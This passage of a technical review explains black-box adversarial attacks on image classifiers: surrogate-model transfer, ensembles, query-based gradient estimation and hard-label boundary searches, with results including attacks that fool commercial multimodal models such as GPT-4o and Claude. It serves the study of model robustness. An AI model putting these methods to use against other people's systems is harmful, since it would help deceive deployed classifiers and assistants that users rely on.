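Using a related class reduced the overall error rate by about a twentieth and the targeted success rate by two fifths. The two groups contain different classes, so part of the gap may have other causes, but the gradient suggests why the targeted success rate should fall more. In an untargeted attack, every term of the gradient includes a push away from the current label. If the surrogate is wrong about the other labels, the image may land in a different wrong class, which still counts as a success. In a targeted attack towards label t, every term includes a pull towards t instead. A surrogate without that class has no slope for it, and the slope for a related class may point in a different direction.

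Undirected damage is also much less useful to a targeted attacker. In the label-blind experiment, the ten-class model was wrong 44% of the time with random noise alone. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each would appear about 5% of the time.

A targeted attack can succeed by adding the same noise pattern to every image, but it is less reliable than computing a separate change for each image. When Lei and colleagues tested a single pattern on three collections of images, it produced the target label 9%, 35% and 76% of the time on average, compared with almost 100% for separate changes. A targeted pattern has to move images with very different features to the same region of feature space, while an untargeted pattern only has to disrupt each image.

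An attacker who can query the target can aim for its actual classes without finding a related class, but this takes many queries if the target returns only labels. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) says that reaching a specific class this way usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries.

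## Why does a substitute model's gradient work?

Attackers can use a surrogate's gradient in place of the target's because models trained for the same task react to some of the same small changes in an input. The gradients therefore share a part, and changes along the rest of the surrogate's gradient have little effect on the target. The attack works better when the shared part is larger, and attackers can enlarge it by choosing a smoother surrogate or combining several surrogates.

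### The transfer attack step by step

1. The attacker obtains a surrogate that does the same task as the target.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the input.
3. The attacker moves the input a short way along that gradient, keeps the change within the budget ε, and repeats from step 2.
4. The attacker submits the result to the target.

Steps 2 and 3 are an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and need no queries to the target.

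An attacker can train a surrogate on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did. For a common task, the attacker can instead download a finished model or train one on public data, without querying the target. Demontis and colleagues tested this case by training the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits, without using the target's labels. Surrogates trained on a fifth of their set did about as well as those trained on all of it. When attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the targets' average error rate was 50% with the smaller training set and 48% with the full one.

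An attacker who can query the target but has no suitable data can train a second network, a generator, to produce inputs. The target labels these inputs and the surrogate learns to match the labels, while the generator learns to produce inputs on which the surrogate and target still disagree. This method replaces the missing data but usually requires a great many queries.

### What limits the damage to the target

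For one short step of Euclidean length ε, Demontis and colleagues' bound follows from the gain formula for any proxy, because a cosine is never more than 1:

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta \le \varepsilon\,\|g\|$$

Here g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. The formula does not include the length of the surrogate's gradient, so a surrogate with a large gradient is no better than one with a small gradient in the same direction.

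The size of the target's gradient limits how much damage an attack can do, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. In the digit experiment, an exact-gradient attack with a budget of 1 caused a 96% error rate in a lightly regularised linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. A strongly regularised SVM, which has smaller gradients, had a 19% error rate under the same attack.

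Gradient alignment determines how close the attacker gets to that limit. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the target's error rate under the transfer attack by its error rate under an exact-gradient attack. This ratio correlated with alignment at 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for Android malware. An attacker can't choose a surrogate by measuring its alignment, because that requires the target's gradient.

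Their remaining factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, does not appear in the bound. They define it as

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat L(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat L(x,y)\big]^2$$

where $\hat L$ is the surrogate's loss and the averages run over surrogates trained on different samples D of the same kind of data. The bound describes a single short step, but a real attack keeps climbing the surrogate's loss until it reaches a peak. If that peak would move when the attacker retrained the surrogate on a new sample, the target probably doesn't have a peak in the same place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, designed an attack that looks for broad, flat peaks for this reason.

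Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are an exception. They have no useful gradient, yet the attacks from every surrogate in the digit experiment raised their error rate from 2% to between 43% and 54% with a budget of 1. One tree checked whether one pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel slightly will cross many such thresholds by accident. The forests were much more robust in the malware test, where the attack could change only a few features.

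### A shared direction plus individual error

The digit experiment also shows how regularisation affects alignment. These are the average cosines between the gradients of models trained on separate data, with a prediction in the last column:

| Type of model | Both lightly regularised | Both strongly regularised | One of each, measured | One of each, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.35 |
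| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 0.29 |
| SVM with curved boundary | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The prediction assumes that each model's gradient is a shared direction plus an error unrelated to the other models' errors. If two models' gradients each have cosine c with the shared direction, they have a cosine of c² with each other. The gradients of two lightly regularised linear SVMs have a cosine of 0.14, so c is about 0.37 for each. For strongly regularised ones, c is about 0.94, so the predicted cosine between a lightly and a strongly regularised SVM is 0.37 × 0.94, or about 0.35. The prediction fits all five types closely, at least for telling 8s from 9s.

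The best surrogate need not resemble the target. A second SVM of the same design had an alignment of 0.14 with a lightly regularised target SVM, while a strongly regularised one had 0.32. With a budget of 2, attacks crafted on the strongly regularised SVM caused an average error rate of 69% across all targets, compared with 22% for attacks crafted on the lightly regularised one.

### Why separately trained models align

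One explanation is that models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries because they have to separate the same classes. Part of this is easy to prove for linear classifiers. If a classifier with score w·x + k correctly gives a positive score to an image a from one class and a negative score to an image b from the other, then w·(b − a) is negative. Moving any image in the direction b − a therefore lowers its score on every linear classifier that gets a and b right, though a small move may not be enough to change the label.

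Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved stronger results about shared adversarial directions for linear classifiers and two-layer ReLU networks. They also found that these directions transfer from the networks to linear classifiers but not necessarily in reverse, and took this as a hint that more complex models make better surrogates. Demontis and colleagues found that less complex models make better surrogates, but they compared models of the same type with different regularisation, so the two results do not directly conflict.

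Saying that two models have similar boundaries describes transfer more than it explains it, since the models could agree on every ordinary photograph and still react differently to faint noise. To explain it, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues proposed in 2019 that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these fragile features, and so will others trained on similar data.

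In one experiment, researchers altered photographs until a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, most of the training pictures looked mislabelled. The new classifier still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful for recognising real objects. This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that a second model can learn them from data.

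If models share fragile features because they learned from the same sources, transfer should depend on those sources. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended more on a shared network design for one type of attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for another. The study did not measure gradients, so the link to fragile features is an interpretation. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studied attacks that make AI agents ignore price limits, reported results that also fit this explanation. In a preliminary test of transfer between image encoders, the attack succeeded about 82% of the time on a standard version of CLIP, a widely used encoder that learned to match images with captions, but only about 39% to 52% of the time on three other encoders.

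Fragile features cannot fully explain why attacks transfer. Training against adversarial examples should teach a model to ignore these features, yet models hardened this way can have more in common with each other than ordinary models do. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an input different classifiers were sensitive to. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers and consistently positive between hardened ones. Attacks also transferred better between hardened classifiers, where a basic gradient attack worked about as well as the best specialised transfer attack. A likely reason is that hardened models have fewer usable features left, mostly the visible shapes of objects, and so rely on the same ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why hardened models can be good surrogates.

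Models respond similarly to changes in pixels, even though they store information differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes ten networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting values. When patterns made to fool one network were added to images, they fooled the other networks about as often, or slightly less. Patterns made for one network's internal values mostly failed on the others, because each network had developed its own way of encoding the same pixels.

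Two networks can still have similar internal geometry, meaning that they place the same pairs of images close together. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured this with a score that is unaffected by rotating either network's representations. They compared CLIP encoders with the encoders of two models that answer questions about images. For some pairs of encoders, the similarity was highest a few layers before the end, while most earlier attacks on such models had used only the final layer. Their attack uses several late layers and did much better than earlier attacks with the same surrogates, but it also differed in other ways, so the gain doesn't come from the extra layers alone.

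### Why several surrogates help

If a gradient is a shared direction plus individual error, averaging the gradients of several surrogates keeps the shared part while the errors partly cancel. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, give a formula for this. They use it for gradients from different crops of one image, but the algebra is the same for different models. If each of K gradients has error variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, then

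$$\text{error variance of the average} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the surrogates' errors are uncorrelated, four surrogates reduce the variance to 25% of its original value, and 64 reduce it to less than 2%. If the correlation ρ between errors is 0.5, four surrogates leave up to 63% of the variance, and 64 leave up to 51%. Adding more surrogates that make the same mistakes therefore helps little.

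The target's peculiarities also limit how closely a substitute's gradient can align with its own. In the digit experiment, averaging ten lightly regularised linear SVMs should raise the alignment with an eleventh from 0.14 to about 0.29. Averaging more could not raise it above 0.37, the target's cosine with the direction the models share. A single strongly regularised SVM reached 0.32.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports diminishing returns from adding surrogates in an attack on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Two surrogates used separately fooled it on 13% and 16% of attempts. Combining them raised this to 41%, but a third and a fourth surrogate added only two percentage points each.

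Adding a different kind of surrogate can help more. Zhao and colleagues first used four CLIP encoders, which probably share some errors, and then added two models from outside the CLIP family. The attack success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

The choice of surrogates can matter more than the number. Many image encoders cut a picture into square patches before processing it. On Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, attacks built on a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70% of images, compared with 6% for a pair with 14-pixel patches and 67% for the set of four. On GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair did worse than the 14-pixel pair, at 79% versus 94%, and the set of four reached 99%. The main advantage of the set of four was that it worked reasonably well on both targets.

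### Scaling up to 64 surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far the gains continue. They downloaded 64 image classifiers and made targeted attacks on seven others, using 100 photographs, five target classes and changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The attack success rate followed

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target model and class. Each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The gains are steady only in this sense, since each additional model contributes less than the one before. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%.

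Liu and colleagues also proved that the loss from using T surrogates instead of the whole population of possible models shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that the surrogates are independent random draws from the same population as the target. They acknowledge that public models trained on the same photographs don't strictly meet this condition, so the support for the logarithmic law comes from the experiments.

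When a standard attack used the plain average of the surrogates' gradients, that average shrank towards zero as the number of surrogates grew. Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the gradients. Cancellation should shrink the average somewhat, and this need not weaken the attack, which rescales the gradient at every step. But the attack also succeeded less often than methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree, so the direction of the average had probably become unreliable too.

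For commercial models that accept images, they switched to 12 CLIP encoders and moved each image's features towards those of a picture of the target class. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

| Target class | Changes of up to 8 brightness levels | Changes of up to 16 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |
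| Average | 47% | 86% |

The study's headline success rate of over 90% applies only to three of the five classes, and only with the larger budget. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4o's description of the image mentioned the target class, even if it also described the real contents. The changes looked more like the target object as the number of surrogates grew, so a model that mentions a cat may sometimes be correctly describing a faint cat that the attacker has drawn. Under a stricter test, which rejected images that looked badly distorted, success was above 30% for most target classes with the smaller budget.

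### Tests on newer models

Transfer attacks still work on much newer models. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels, Zhao and colleagues' attack using four CLIP encoders succeeded on 97% of 100 image pairs for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on 60% and 61% for the two GPT-6 models. Nie and colleagues averaged 77% on ten commercial models with only three CLIP encoders. Attacks limited to smaller changes succeeded much less often. When Nie and colleagues halved the limit to 8 levels, their average on six of the models fell from 81% to 48%. At 4 levels, no attack that Zhao and colleagues tried succeeded on more than 20% of images for the GPT-6 models.

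These studies defined success differently from Liu and colleagues. The attacker tries to make the model describe the altered image as if it were another picture, and an AI judge scores how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues counted scores above 0.3 as successes, while Nie and colleagues required scores above 0.5.

The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. M-Attack, an earlier method, succeeded on 29% of images for GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' tests, but on 2% in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which used a threshold of 0.8. The best attack in that comparison reached 54% on GPT-4o and 18% on GPT-5.4. So attackers can often push a new model's description towards another picture, but much less often make it match closely.

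### Undertrained surrogates

A surrogate can work better if the attacker stops training it early, even though this makes it a worse classifier. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of their CIFAR-10 networks throughout 90 passes through the training data (epochs). They attacked each copy by changing images by up to 5% of the pixel range, then tested the altered images on fully trained targets, which were about 95% accurate on ordinary images.

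| Target network | Accuracy left, fully trained surrogate | Accuracy left, undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| SENet18 | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.9% | 2.2% |

The surrogate in all five rows was a ResNet18, so the advantage also held for targets of other designs. In a separate test between two ResNet18 networks, the best copies came from epochs 20 to 40. For nearly all the attacks tested, the same copy worked best against every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on their own models, without querying the target.

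Gradient alignment explains only part of this result. It rose sharply after epoch 30, when the researchers cut the training step size to a tenth, and transfer improved at the same time. But in many cases alignment then stayed high until the end of training while transfer got worse.

Miller and Vosoughi attribute the later decline to the curvature of the surrogate's loss. Curvature was lowest around the best epochs and higher at the end of training, which suggests that the fully trained networks had more narrow peaks where an attack could get stuck. In a statistical model that also controlled for surrogate type, alignment and curvature accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack.

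The exceptions support this account. MobileNetV2 was the only surrogate whose curvature did not dip partway through training, and it gained the least from stopping early. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 target kept 21.1% accuracy against attacks from an undertrained MobileNetV2 and 20.9% against attacks from a fully trained one. With a DenseNet121 surrogate, stopping early reduced the same target's accuracy from 17.1% to 5.3%. The effect of stopping early also disappeared when both the surrogate and the target had effective adversarial training.

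Developers who test a model against transfer attacks have often used a second, fully trained copy of the same network as the worst case. These results show that this test can make a model look much safer than it is.

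## How do a few queries correct a proxy?

When the target returns scores, the attacker can use each query to measure how the loss changes along one direction. An attacker with a proxy can check whether the proxy's direction raises the loss on the current image, reverse it if not, and find useful directions that the proxy misses. Checking takes only one or two queries per step, but finding new directions takes far more because an image has so many possible directions.

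### Estimating a gradient with random steps

Write g for the target's gradient and u for a random direction of length 1. A query a small distance σ along u gives the slope of the loss in that direction:

$$\frac{L(x+\sigma u)-L(x)}{\sigma} \approx g\cdot u$$

As in the method of Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker multiplies each of q random directions by the slope along it and adds the results. Their version also steps backwards along each direction, which doubles the number of queries but cancels most of the error from curvature.

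If the directions are at right angles to each other, their squared cosines with the gradient add up, by Pythagoras' theorem. A full set of d directions has a total of 1, so a random direction contributes 1/d on average, and q of them give an estimate with a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{q/d}$$

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, d = 150,528, and 50 directions give a cosine of 0.018. Reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 1,500 directions, and reaching 0.5 takes about 37,600.

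Such poor gradient estimates can still produce successful attacks. Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose inputs have 268,203 values, using 50 random directions per step and no surrogate. Successful attacks took an average of 1,309 queries, or about 26 steps. Each step's estimate had a cosine of only about 0.014 with the true gradient, but the errors differed from step to step and so partly cancelled.

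The attacker can also reduce the number of directions to search. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so Cheng and colleagues drew random patterns on a 50 by 50 grid and enlarged them to fit the image. This left 7,500 values to search and reduced the average to 910 queries.

### What a proxy is worth

A proxy whose cosine with the gradient is α contributes α² to the sum of squares, while a random direction contributes 1/d. With exact measurements, the proxy therefore contributes as much as about α²d random directions, or about 376 when α = 0.05 and d = 150,528. An attacker who learns only whether the loss rises or falls along each random direction needs π/2 times as many to match the proxy.

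An attacker who combines the proxy with q random directions gets a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{q}{d}}$$

Combining fifty random directions with this proxy gives a cosine of 0.053, compared with 0.050 for the proxy alone and 0.018 for the random directions alone. In a 2025 paper on hard-label attacks, Ma and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same directions gives a higher cosine.

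A proxy's value depends on the image's size. For a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, a proxy whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.05 gives less information than eight random directions.

Fifty queries hardly improve the proxy in a single step, but they matter more over a whole attack. A surrogate that repeats the same error stays at a cosine of 0.05 with the true gradient, however many steps the attacker takes. If the gradient keeps the same direction, an estimate built from random directions reaches the same cosine after 376 queries and 0.18 after 5,000.

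### Guided evolutionary strategies

Maheswaranathan and colleagues designed guided evolutionary strategies for general optimisation problems in machine learning, where a correlated direction is often available but the true gradient is not. Ordinary random search draws its steps from a round cloud of possibilities. Their method stretches the cloud along recent surrogate gradients, so that it samples those directions more strongly. Each trial step is

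$$e = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{w}{d}}\;a + \sqrt{\frac{1-w}{k}}\;U b\right)$$

where U contains k perpendicular directions that span the last k surrogate gradients, a is random noise over all d values, and b is random noise over those k directions. The weight w sets how much of the search ignores the surrogate. At w = 1 the method is an ordinary random search, and at w = 0 it tries only the surrogate's directions.

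The method measures the objective at x + e and x − e and multiplies e by the difference. On average, the resulting step is proportional to Σg, where the matrix Σ describes the shape of the cloud. For an attacker raising the loss, a short step of this kind changes the loss in proportion to

$$g\cdot\Sigma g = \frac{w}{d}\,\|g\|^2 + \frac{1-w}{k}\,\|U^{\top}g\|^2$$

Both terms are squares, so the expected step never lowers the loss. If the surrogate points the wrong way, the measured difference is negative and reverses the step. If the surrogate is at right angles to the gradient, only the first term remains. A bad surrogate therefore wastes queries without misdirecting the search. This holds for short steps, but a long one can overshoot.

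The best weight for a single estimate usually either relies entirely on the surrogate or ignores it. With one pair of measurements, one surrogate direction and 150,528 values, mixing is best only when the surrogate's cosine is between 0.0026 and 0.0058. Because the cosine is usually unknown, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used w = ½ in all their experiments. An even split also lets part of the search find what the surrogate misses.

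### Measuring the proxy before using it

Cheng and colleagues' prior-guided method estimates the cosine and sets the weight to match:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient and scale it to length 1. Call this direction v.
2. Measure the slope of the target's loss along v with one query. This slope equals α‖g‖.
3. Measure the slopes along ten random directions. The average squared slope is about ‖g‖²/d, which gives an estimate of ‖g‖.
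4. Divide the first result by the second to get α. If it is negative, reverse v.
5. Use α to calculate a weight λ, and build each search direction as √λ·v + √(1−λ)·r, where r is a random direction at right angles to v.

Ten random directions reveal almost nothing about where the gradient points, but they are enough to estimate its length to within about 22%. The length also changes slowly, so the method measures it only once every ten steps.

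For q search directions, the best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

With d = 150,528 and q = 50, this gives:

| Cosine α of the surrogate's gradient | Weight λ | What the method does |
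|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0026 | 0 | Ignores the surrogate |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | Mixes |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | Mixes |
| 0.025 | 0.17 | Mixes |
| Above 0.026 | 1 | Follows the surrogate alone |

A small weight on the surrogate has a large effect because all 50 search directions share the same surrogate component, which adds up across them while the random components partly cancel.

When the cosine α is 0.05, the method follows the surrogate alone. This saves 50 queries, which would have raised the cosine only to 0.053. With ten search directions instead of 50, the method would follow the surrogate alone at any cosine of 0.011 or higher.

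Measuring the surrogate's direction separately uses the queries better than mixing it into every search direction. At α = 0.02, Cheng and colleagues' error formula implies a cosine of about 0.022 for the mixed approach. Measuring the surrogate's direction separately and adding it to 50 purely random ones would give 0.027.

The method still saved many queries in their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 network as the surrogate. These are the average numbers of queries for successful attacks:

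| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions only | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Surrogate with a fixed weight of 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| Surrogate with the calculated weight | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Calculated weight and coarse patterns | 649 | 250 | 232 |

All success rates were between 97% and 100%. Unlike a fixed weight, the calculated weight fell during the attack as the surrogate became less accurate.

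These counts also depend on settings that have little to do with the theory. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, reran the prior-guided method with a rival method's default settings. The median fell from 282 to 90 queries on Inception-v3, from 128 to 48 on VGG-16 and from 62 to 16 on ResNet-50.

### Following the surrogate until it fails

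An attacker can try the surrogate's gradient without estimating α. The 2020 switching attack by Ma and colleagues does this and reverses the step if the target's loss falls. If the opposite step also lowers the loss, the attack takes whichever of the two lowers it less. Each step uses one or two queries. A second version estimates the gradient from 50 random directions whenever both steps fail.

They compared these attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For one of the four target networks, with a Euclidean budget and any wrong answer counting as a success, the results were:

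| Method | Attack success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient, never reversed | 80.5% | 39 | 10 |
| Surrogate's gradient, reversed when the loss falls | 97.3% | 139 | 14 |
| The same, with random directions when both steps fail | 99.4% | 638 | 60 |
| Prior-guided method | 99.1% | 1,101 | 468 |
| Random directions only | 99.4% | 1,622 | 1,173 |

The query counts leave out failed attacks, so the first row looks cheap partly because that attack fails on the harder images.

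In another test, Ma and colleagues replaced the surrogate's gradient with random noise. The switching attack still succeeded on 81.8% of images, but averaged 751 queries. With real surrogates, it succeeded on 96% to 99% and averaged 48 to 147 queries. Checking and reversing steps is therefore enough to fool the target on most of these small images, and the surrogate mainly reduces the number of queries.

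Switching helps less in targeted attacks. On one network trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of slightly larger photographs, switching raised the success rate from 4.3% to 74.7%. Random directions alone reached 87.6%, but used three times as many queries.

Lord and colleagues improved the fallback for when the surrogate's gradient fails in both directions. Their attack picks random weights for the surrogate's class scores and follows the gradient of the weighted sum. This limits the search to changes that affect the surrogate's class scores. A surrogate with 1,000 classes has at most 1,000 independent directions to try, compared with 268,203 in the full input space of Inception-v3. As soon as one direction raises the target's loss, the attack returns to the surrogate's ordinary gradient.

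With one ResNet-152 surrogate and 2,000 ImageNet images per target, they found:

| Target | Median queries | Attack success rate | Success rate without the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% |
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% |

More surrogates reduced the need for the fallback. With four, the surrogates' gradients alone fooled Inception-v3 on 80.2% of images.

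The medians are low because the surrogate's gradient works almost at once on most images. When the attack needs the fallback, it typically uses about ten times as many queries on it as on the gradient. Lord and colleagues conclude that earlier methods relied too little on surrogates. However, the surrogate and target networks in their tests were trained on the same photographs, which favours transfer.

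### A substitute for the missing score

All these methods need to see the loss change, which the hard-label setting prevents. The 2018 substitute score by Ilyas and colleagues is the share of noisy copies of an image that keep the wanted label t. With n noise patterns δᵢ of strength μ, it is

$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(x+\mu\delta_i)=t\big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the target returns a ranked list of labels, the attacker can use the average position of t in the list instead.

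The substitute score changes only near the boundary, so the attack starts from a photograph that the target already labels t. It moves this image closer to the original picture, estimates the gradient of the substitute score, follows that gradient away from the boundary, and repeats these steps.

Estimating the score takes many queries because each one returns only a yes or a no. Near the boundary, these answers have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the attacker would need about 13,500 queries for each score to tell 0.50 from 0.51 with 95% reliability. The search can work despite many mistakes, but it also has to estimate a gradient from these noisy scores at every step.

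Ilyas and colleagues ran a similar search on a target that returned its top label and that label's score. The median attack took 49,624 queries. When the target returned the label without the score, the attack took about 54 times as many.

### Searching for the nearest boundary

A method that needs fewer queries uses distance instead of noise. The attacker can move from the original image in any direction until the label changes. The distance to that point varies smoothly with the direction, even though the label does not, so the attacker can search for the direction with the shortest distance.

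To measure the distance, the attacker repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. Repeating this for every random direction would take many queries, but an earlier attack called Sign-OPT needs only one per direction. It tilts the current direction slightly and queries an image at the old distance. The boundary is closer in the new direction if the label there is wrong, and farther away if the label is still correct.

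Each query gives only the sign of the change. The theory in Ma and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that this costs surprisingly little. For q random directions, the expected squared cosine is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right)$$

For large q, this means a cosine about 80% as high as exact measurements would give.

Ma and colleagues' method adds surrogate gradients to the search. The attacker follows the current direction on the surrogate until the surrogate's label changes, which takes no queries to the target. At that point, the attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin, the gap between its score for the correct label and its highest other score. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, which the attacker could not compute directly.

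A sign gives every direction the same weight, however good the direction is, so treating the surrogate's gradient as one more direction with a sign would waste most of its value. The paper's main method, Prior-OPT, first uses signs to combine all the random directions into one. It then uses extra queries to measure the distance accurately for just two directions, the surrogate's and the combined one, and weights each by its measured slope.

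For α = 0.05, d = 150,528 and 50 directions in total, their formulas give these expected cosines:

| Directions and measurements | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 50 random directions, signs only | 0.015 |
| Surrogate and 49 random directions, signs only | 0.021 |
| The same directions, combined by Prior-OPT | 0.052 |

In the experiments, each attack kept shrinking the change to each image until it ran out of queries. Size here means the average Euclidean length of the change across 1,000 ImageNet images, when any wrong answer counted. Ma and colleagues treated a length below about 12.3 as a success.

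| Target and surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, none (Sign-OPT) | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101, one | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101, five | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Vision transformer, none (Sign-OPT) | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Vision transformer, ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Vision transformer, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

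On ResNet-101, an attack using one surrogate did better with 2,000 queries than Sign-OPT did with 5,000. On the vision transformer, a surrogate with a very different design helped the attack at first but later hurt it. Adding ConViT, also a type of transformer, as a surrogate restored the advantage. The theory compares methods that use the same number of directions, so it doesn't account for Prior-OPT's additional distance measurements, which may not be worth the extra queries when the surrogate is poor.

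On the same vision transformer, Prior-OPT was behind SQBA, a 2024 attack that also uses a surrogate, after 1,000 queries, but ahead by the time each had used 5,000. At 1,000 queries, SQBA had reached an average length of 12.9 with ConViT alone, while Prior-OPT was still at 26.5 with two surrogates. Prior-OPT can also start from a direction found by an ordinary transfer attack, which reduced its length after 1,000 queries from 42.8 to 29.1 with the ResNet-50 surrogate.

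Targeted attacks are harder to guide, because the current direction may lead to the wanted class on the target but not on the surrogate. The attacker then has to aim for a different class on the surrogate. On Inception-v4, with two surrogates, Prior-OPT was ahead of the signs-only version at 1,000 queries, with an average length of 60.2, compared with 69.5. By 20,000 queries it was well behind, at 18.0 compared with 10.8, despite its better expected cosine at each step.

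### Attacks without a surrogate in 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which replaces the surrogate with a proxy computed from the image itself. DPAttack chooses its starting direction without any queries. It divides the image into small blocks and measures how much the image varies at each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine detail. It then generates random noise that is strongest at the frequencies where the image varies most, and uses the signs of that noise as the starting direction.

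The idea is that models are most sensitive at the frequencies where images vary most. On a vision transformer, sensitivity and image variation had correlations of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the colour channel. On a ResNet-50, however, the correlation was only 0.03 for brightness, the most sensitive channel.

The starting direction worked well on the ResNet-50 anyway. The average distance to the boundary was 0.078 per pixel value, compared with 0.315 for uniform random noise. Coloured squares and plain blocks of equal sign did almost as well, at 0.091 and 0.108. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from coherent patches, not from matching the image's frequencies.

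DPAttack then refines the pattern by reversing the signs of groups of values and keeping the changes that bring the boundary closer. It keeps neighbouring values with the same sign together, so it has about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of some 150,000 separate values.

With changes limited to 0.05 per pixel value, it fooled the ResNet-50 on 55.0% of 200 images within 50 queries. ADBA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison when few queries were allowed, fooled it on 22.5%. The gap was smaller at 1,000 queries, with success rates of 97.5% and 93.5%.

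These results are not directly comparable with those for Prior-OPT, because a change of 0.05 to every value in such an image has a Euclidean length of 19.4, well above the 12.3 that Ma and colleagues allowed. Still, DPAttack shows that an attacker without a surrogate can fool a target on many images in a few dozen queries, even when the target returns only labels.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes an attack that needs scores but no surrogate trained in advance. Instead, it trains a tiny network for each image during the attack, which is in effect a surrogate for that image alone. The network learns from the results of the queries so far to predict how well a given change will work. The attack uses these predictions to improve the next change many times before querying the target again.

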